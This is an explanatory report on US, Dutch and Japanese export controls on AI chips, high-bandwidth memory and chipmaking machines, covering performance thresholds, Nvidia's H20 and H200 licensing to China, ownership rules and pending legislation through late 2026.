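# Export controls on AI chips and computing power: how they work, who captures the value, and what they do to competition and safety

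## AI chips, their supply chain and the reasons for controlling them

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain processors, or the machines and memory needed to make them, to certain countries and customers. The United States introduced the first broad set in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, and has revised it several times since, most recently in November 2026. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines made by their own companies. All these rules rest on the idea that governments can control computing power ("compute") more easily than any other ingredient of advanced AI. How true that is depends on what the chips do and who makes them.

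### What the chips do

Most current AI models are neural networks, which combine an input with a very long list of numbers, called weights, to produce an output. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer runs text through the network, measures the error in its prediction of the next word, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the trained model, called inference, requires only the prediction step, but the computer has to repeat it for every piece of every answer. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units does them much faster than an ordinary processor.

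As a common rule of thumb, training an AI model takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 95 years, and ten thousand would need about three and a half days. In practice they would take a good deal longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

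AI chips also need fast memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, divides inference into two stages. The first reads the question and requires a lot of arithmetic. The second writes the answer, and the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory to do so. In this second stage, memory speed often matters more than processor speed. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires.

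Developers have bought more and more of this hardware because training with more compute has produced better models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from larger clusters and budgets. The improvement in models was also fairly predictable. Researchers found "scaling laws", under which a model's average prediction error (its loss) falls as a power of the compute used in training. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Each such reduction is small, but the gains continued as compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

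Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but as Sastry and colleagues point out, they are a poor guide to when the model will manage a particular task. Better algorithms have also raised what a given amount of compute can do, and some specialised systems do impressive work with far less of it. Even so, a developer who wants to build the most capable general models needs a very large number of chips. Developers also need chips to run models after training, and Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates from around 2020 in which inference took between 60% and 90% of AI computing.

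### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the circuits and writes the software for Rubin, one of the two processor families that make up most of its output in 2026, but it owns no chip factory. Tom's Hardware, in *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, while Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia chips. Sastry and colleagues put the share above 90% in 2024, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of global capacity.

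To turn the design into silicon, a factory uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a wafer, layer after layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that older "immersion" machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, still print most layers on every advanced chip. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines. ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025 and reported sales of 300 new lithography systems of all kinds that year, which are small numbers for an industry of this size.

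The factory belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Taiwan's TSMC makes Rubin, as well as the in-house chips of the big American cloud companies. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, Samsung's at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%. Those shares cover every sort of chip, including the cheap ones in televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. For the most advanced manufacturing processes of 2020, Sastry and colleagues cite a split of about 90% for TSMC and 10% for Samsung.

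Three companies supply nearly all the HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (rounded, so the total is 101%). It lists no other firm. Shares can shift quickly, as SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. China's CXMT is only now expanding its HBM production. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives it 9% of the third-quarter market for all DRAM, the ordinary memory that is stacked to make HBM.

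The processor dies and memory stacks then go onto an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and the finished package goes into a server in a data centre. Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Drawing on customs records, its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

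Restricted access to this supply chain has limited Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. The successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, which lacks EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, but Nvidia's chips are much more powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper, Epoch AI's estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The estimates have wide margins, but even at the extremes Huawei's total computing power is near or below 6% of Nvidia's.

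### Why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or weights

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that a government can control compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated industry makes it. They rated compute, the other inputs to AI and the finished model as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
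|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, and some are more secure than others. The detectability rating is based on the size of large clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. A more serious problem is that a satellite picture of a data centre does not show whose model is running inside, or whether the machines are being used for AI at all.

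Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and that two users cannot have the same second of processor time. But this power belongs to the holder, so once a government has let a chip leave the country, it needs a way to influence what the holder does. Most AI developers rent their chips over a network (remote access), so controlling shipments alone does not determine who can use the chips.

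Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish speeds and memory sizes, so a regulator can write a numerical limit into law. Talent has no comparable measure; citation counts are about the best available. However, published speeds leave out software and networking, which both affect a cluster's actual performance. The supply chain is also concentrated, at least for now, as the figures above show. Concentration is the property most likely to change, because a firm or country shut out of the chain has a strong incentive to build another.

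Data and algorithms are different because they are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. Once a researcher has posted a method online, removing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Model weights are an intermediate case. Few organisations can produce the best ones, and a company can keep them secret, but a thief who gets the file may need only a few dozen chips to run it. A US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced models, but the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on weights among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removed.

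Controlling compute is not sufficient on its own. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, that small specialised models could be dangerous, and that controls could concentrate power or intrude on privacy. They still argue that rules have a better chance of working on compute than on any other input to AI.

### What an export control is

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. Other governments license exports from their own territory, and China has responded to the American rules with export controls on raw materials that chipmakers need.

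The permission is an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can review applications case by case, which gives the seller a real chance of approval, or under a presumption of denial, which means it will nearly always refuse. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still had to apply for a licence, but they were more likely to get one.

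Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and the buyer. Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an American arms embargo, covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules name Macau separately. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies wherever in the world a firm takes delivery if the firm or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

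The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and foundries then needed a licence to send them finished chips, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. American law can bind a foundry in Taiwan because the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Advanced chip production depends heavily on such equipment, so the rule applies very widely.

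### What governments want from the controls

Officials most often say the controls are meant to keep advanced computing out of the hands of rival armed forces and security services. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists military applications, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance as the uses that the January 2025 rule set out to prevent. The rule was also meant to promote American technological leadership, a broader aim that includes civilian AI. It addressed safety too. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it offered access to the best models and large chip clusters to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures.

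Bargaining power and revenue became prominent reasons for the controls in 2025. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and in August the government arranged to take a share of the revenue from these sales.

These aims conflict. A control is useful in a negotiation only if the government is willing to give it up, but each concession allows exports that it would block for military reasons. Taking a share of sales raises money only if the chips are exported. Even the pursuit of a lead can support opposite policies, because Washington can deny chips to others or try to make the world depend on American ones. When the Commerce Department dropped the January 2025 rule, it said that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". Nvidia and AMD had complained that limits could push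 countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News in *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

The licence terms of January 2026 seem intended to serve several aims at once. They allow sales to China but cap total shipments of a product there at half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for keeping the controls after the administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of the more powerful H200. BIS announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), saw this wording as a sign of a split between agencies.

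### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised and tightened the 2022 rules.
- December 2024: BIS brought high-bandwidth memory under control, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs read as an effort to close loopholes.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted most of the world into tiers of access to chips.
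- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- January 2026: BIS began to review licences for certain chips to China and Macau case by case.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to rented computing power in foreign data centres and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, with effect from 19 November.

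## How US rules decide which chips and buyers need a licence

The United States sorts AI chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. BIS's measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H100 runs at half that speed with sixteen-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP stays the same. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest figure. BIS doesn't count the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which requires half the numbers in the calculation to be zeros that the chip can skip.

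The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 mm², giving a density of 19.4. BIS added this measure because a seller who could not export one large chip might offer several small ones with the same combined speed. Each small chip would have a low TPP, but its density would be as high as the large chip's.

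The table shows both measures, calculated from Nvidia's published specifications for the server versions of its chips. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Its density figure is based on an assumed two dies of about 800 mm² each.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
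| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

The US government first restricted Nvidia by direct instruction in August 2022, before BIS had published any threshold. In a filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, Nvidia reported that officials wanted to address the risk of "military end use" in China.

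Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, exceeded the first limit by 4% and met the second exactly, so BIS probably chose the limits to cover it.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one specification. It made the A800 and the H800 for China with links of 400 gigabytes a second and did not reduce the speed of their AI arithmetic. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips must constantly exchange results and may have to wait for each other. They matter much less for running a model that fits on one chip or a few.

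BIS closed this route a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had received 43 public comments on the original rule, including a complaint that only a small group of experts could understand it. The agency disagreed, but it simplified the calculation anyway and dropped the test of link speed. Since 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if it meets any one of these tests:

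- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more.

BIS treats chips in the lower part of this range more leniently, and under an exception, sellers of some of them can notify the agency instead of applying for a licence. Only the first test applies to chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

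The A800 and H800 both failed the new rule on TPP alone. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit. At that level only the third test, on density, applies, and the H20's density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia made the H20 by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity on the H100's large die. The density test made this wasteful design necessary, because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 must cover more than 740 mm² to stay under 3.2. The 2023 rule therefore reduced the speed of the chips China could buy and increased the silicon needed per unit of speed.

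### Memory bandwidth and the H20

None of the 2023 tests limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, which is an advantage in inference because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token.

The H20 was a poor chip for training but a fairly good one for inference. A model with 70 billion weights stored in eight bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 is therefore somewhat faster when serving one user, although it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H100 is faster when serving many users, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them, while the arithmetic grows with the number of users. At two operations per weight, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous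 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. These figures leave out the memory needed for the conversations themselves, which takes up bandwidth on both chips.

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* attributes this to the chip's speed compared with Chinese alternatives and to Chinese developers' preference for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

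In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. BIS had not changed the published thresholds. As in 2022, it imposed the requirement by informing the company, which is quick but leaves other sellers unsure where the limit is.

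The administration reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese firms might already be able to get components as good as the H20 or better, according to *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين* in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, replied that the H20 was well ahead of anything Huawei could produce, especially in memory. The expected supply of Huawei chips seems to support Moolenaar. Tom's Hardware cited an expected output of only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors at Huawei's manufacturer in 2025, though that figure assumed that production would stay the same as the year before.

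Moolenaar proposed a moving limit rather than a return to the ban. The limit would sit just above the best chip that China can make in volume, so American firms could compete for Chinese customers without giving them abilities they lacked. Setting it would require good intelligence about Chinese factories, and sellers would have to plan around a limit that rises without notice.

Moolenaar also pointed out that a chip below every threshold can still need a licence if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. He cited reports that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, probably on a cluster large enough to count as a supercomputer. The government still licensed H20 sales in August, in return for 15% of the revenue.

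### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. This was a much bigger concession than the H20, because the H200 has more than six times the TPP and faster memory. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, argued that American exports would weaken Huawei's incentive to catch up. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025).

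The rule that carried out the decision took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The H200 is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names in the rule as an example, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. The B200 far exceeds both limits. The bandwidth limit corrects the omission that had made the H20 attractive.

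The easier review covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first to qualify for it. BIS still presumes denial for chips sent from any other country, and for chips going to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owns in Malaysia.

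An applicant then has to certify a series of points, and BIS goes back to presuming denial if the certification is missing:

1. Total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The introduction to the rule counts shipments and the legal text counts TPP, which comes to the same thing for identical chips.
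2. The exports will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips, and they will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users.
3. The chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and nobody on the relevant US lists will receive them or use them remotely.
4. The customer has procedures for checking its own customers and has described its physical security. The applicant must also name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A customer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
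5. An independent laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample of each batch.

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, memory and links, so a false specification would be fairly easy to find. The promise about foundry capacity is much harder to test because it depends on what TSMC would have made for other customers. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thought fit. For remote use, the exporter mostly passes on what the Chinese customer has told it, and the laboratory finishes its tests before the customer starts using the chips.

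The 50% cap is also looser than it may seem, because it limits total exports but not their pace. It counts American sales from the product's launch up to the date of the application. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, so Nvidia started with an allowance based on well over a year of American sales and could in principle have used all of it at once.

### What BIS approved and what Nvidia shipped

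Outsiders can rarely see how BIS uses its discretion, because the law normally requires it to keep licence applications confidential. But on 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of the Nvidia and AMD applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868, across 21 applications, as of 11 May.

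BIS had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips the companies asked for between December and May. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as slightly more, so the approved chips would add at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Under the 50% cap, exporting all the approved chips would require American sales of at least 1.76 million of the same products, and exporting all 3.4 million would require at least 6.8 million.

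The records name several well-known buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

These four account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it links to the Chinese military, so the Pentagon and the Commerce Department assessed them very differently. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, Outlook India reported. But the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. It excludes military users as export law defines them and companies on certain Commerce and Treasury lists, but it does not use the Pentagon's list. Freedom Bunker also refers to the 2026 edition of the Pentagon's list, so a company could have joined it after BIS approved its chips.

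Less is public about the other buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, including firms with ties to blacklisted companies or military suppliers. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. Mast's comments did not make clear whether BIS had approved sales through them.

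Very few of the licensed sales seem to have happened. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver the first H200s by mid-February, and Reuters expected 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). By May none had arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The released records do not show how many chips reached China. American licensing was not the only obstacle, because Beijing had been discouraging its companies from buying.

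Nvidia responded to the release that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". It said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The Commerce Department said its licensing followed the January rule, which it said added significant national security requirements. AMD said it complied with the law. None of the three replies addressed McGuire's objection to the choice of buyers.

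Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. So the company kept a sizeable Chinese business even though it sold hardly any of its most powerful licensed product.

### Headquarters, owners and foreign-made chips

The licence requirement also depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, because a Chinese company could otherwise get around the chip thresholds by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. The 2023 rule presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies wherever they are located. It also extended licence requirements to more countries where BIS feared diversion, but presumed approval for other buyers there.

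This test does not cover a foreign company that has no Chinese parent but serves Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule addresses part of that gap. According to Holland & Knight, it adds a licence requirement for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

For chips made abroad, whether the foreign direct product rule applies also depends on where the chip is going and who will get it. If TSMC makes a chip above the thresholds and the buyer's parent company is in Beijing, the sale needs an American licence even if no American company takes part.

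The Entity List applies to parties by name, so it traditionally did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. BIS set out to change this with the Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. It applies in the same way to BIS's list of military end users and to some people and firms under Treasury sanctions.

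National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how to count ownership. Listed companies' stakes are added together, so if two of them own 30% and 20% of a firm, the rule covers it. If a listed company owns half of a second firm and the second owns half of a third, the rule also covers the third, even though the listed company's economic share in it is only a quarter. Control does not count as ownership, so the rule would not automatically apply to a firm if a listed company appointed most of its board but held 49% of its shares.

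If an affiliate's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the affiliate, even if they come from the smaller shareholder. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* adds that this principle also covers the foreign direct product rule. Huawei is subject to a special version of that rule. If Huawei held 10% of a firm and another listed company held 40%, the firm would face Huawei's restrictions on foreign-made goods.

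The Affiliates Rule would add less to the controls on the most powerful AI chips than these examples suggest, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It would mainly affect other controlled goods, and joint ventures whose ultimate parent is outside China.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earths. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but the day before, BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027, the new end date of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the text, so the restrictions come back after that date unless the agency acts again.

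While the rule is suspended, a seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer must still find out how much it owns or apply for a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The firm also notes that BIS can reinstate the whole rule without further notice. Sellers therefore have to prepare for its return, which depends largely on negotiations over minerals.

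### The AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS made all of these changes by regulation or direct instruction, and it can undo them the same way. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would move part of the decision to Congress. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the bill's original text would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. This would be a weak check, because a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

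Lawmakers have since revised the bill to include an outright ban, but accounts of the new text conflict. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them, while Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Either version would replace the current presumption of denial for those chips with a prohibition that BIS could not lift by changing its review policy. Faisal says the ban targets the generation above the H200, so it is unclear whether the bill would stop the sales that BIS licensed in 2026.

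In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking machines. According to Eastland, he was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. This route is promising because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the measure could still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill before the final vote.

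## Controls on chipmaking machines and memory

A ban on selling chips works only while the buyer cannot make comparable ones, so the October 2022 rules also restricted the machines that a Chinese factory would need to make them. The United States and its allies have since extended the controls to more machines and to memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), told senators that chips give China computing power now, while machines would let it produce its own later. Controls on machines are harder to write than controls on chips because most of the machines also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and many of the suppliers are Dutch or Japanese.

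### Lithography

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, at the urging of the first Trump administration. The ban covers the whole country and began before any Chinese factory had such a machine, so China has none to maintain or upgrade. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counts this as a success in its 2026 report because China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. "5-nanometre" is a label for a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own EUV machines until after 2030.

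China can instead use older immersion machines and expose the same layer several times. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the lens, and k cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres, or 72 for a line and the gap beside it. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, so they can in theory fit a line and a gap into about 20 nanometres. The finest wires on TSMC's 7-nanometre chips repeat every 40 nanometres, which is too close together for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. It can make them by printing every second line and then filling in the rest, as TSMC did when it began 7-nanometre production in 2018. But each extra pass takes machine time, and a small misalignment between passes can ruin the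 chip.

The Netherlands has required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors, since September 2023, and for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Licensing still allows many sales. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), most buyers in China could still get the NXT:1980 in October 2025, although it can make 7-nanometre processors and the dies for advanced HBM.

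The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that China's share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, and that China spent $38 billion with the major foreign equipment makers in 2024. Some of this was ordinary demand for older chips, but such a fast rise suggests that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines while they could still buy them. China has no proven alternative of its own. The Shanghai company SMEE has announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips, but nobody has confirmed its use in production. ASML took 15 years to get from its first commercial immersion machine to one that TSMC could use for 7-nanometre chips.

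For the older machines, the controls depend mostly on which factory will use them. Regulators therefore have to try to identify advanced factories before they are equipped, because a factory may have all the machines it needs by the time governments agree that it is advanced. The committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai while the company was not on the Entity List.

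### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, though companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it. It added several types of chipmaking machine to the control list and widened the foreign direct product rule to cover more machines made abroad, including those containing a chip or other component that required American technology to make. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so in principle the rule applies to most of the world's equipment makers.

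BIS exempted machines exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, and left it to those governments to write matching controls. A companion rule added Chinese factories and toolmakers to the Entity List and applied stricter rules on foreign-made goods to some of them. BIS also gave sellers eight new warning signs of a suspicious order.

The same rule introduced the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Sellers need a licence to send China any stack that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, a limit that every HBM generation then in production exceeded. The control applies to Korean memory as well as American, because SK Hynix and Samsung use American technology. But it covers only separate stacks. Memory already packaged with a processor counts as part of the processor, so every H20 or H200 that BIS licenses brings HBM into China.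 Ordinary memory chips remain uncontrolled.

### Servicing and spare parts

Lithography machines need regular repairs, replacement parts and software updates. American companies may not provide these to advanced Chinese factories, because the October 2022 rule also restricts what Americans may do to support advanced chip production in China. The Netherlands and Japan have no equivalent ban. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in factories known to make advanced chips, including types they can no longer sell there.

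A ban on servicing would probably reduce output, but it is uncertain by how much. The House committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese factories had used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. The American government also struggles to trace machines. Its inspectors need permission from Beijing, which can take months, and Chinese security staff escort them.

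### Design software and foundries

Chinese chip designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, although Beijing supports domestic rivals such as Empyrean. Washington controls only some of this software, and since August 2022 it has required export licences for programs used to design chips with the newest type of transistor. In May 2025 BIS told the three companies that they needed an export licence for China generally, but it lifted the requirement in July as part of a trade deal. Designers that are not on the Entity List can therefore still buy most of these programs. The December 2024 rule made clear that a key that unlocks or renews controlled software is subject to the same controls as the software. Customers usually have to renew their software licences, so a seller can cut off a program it supplied years ago.

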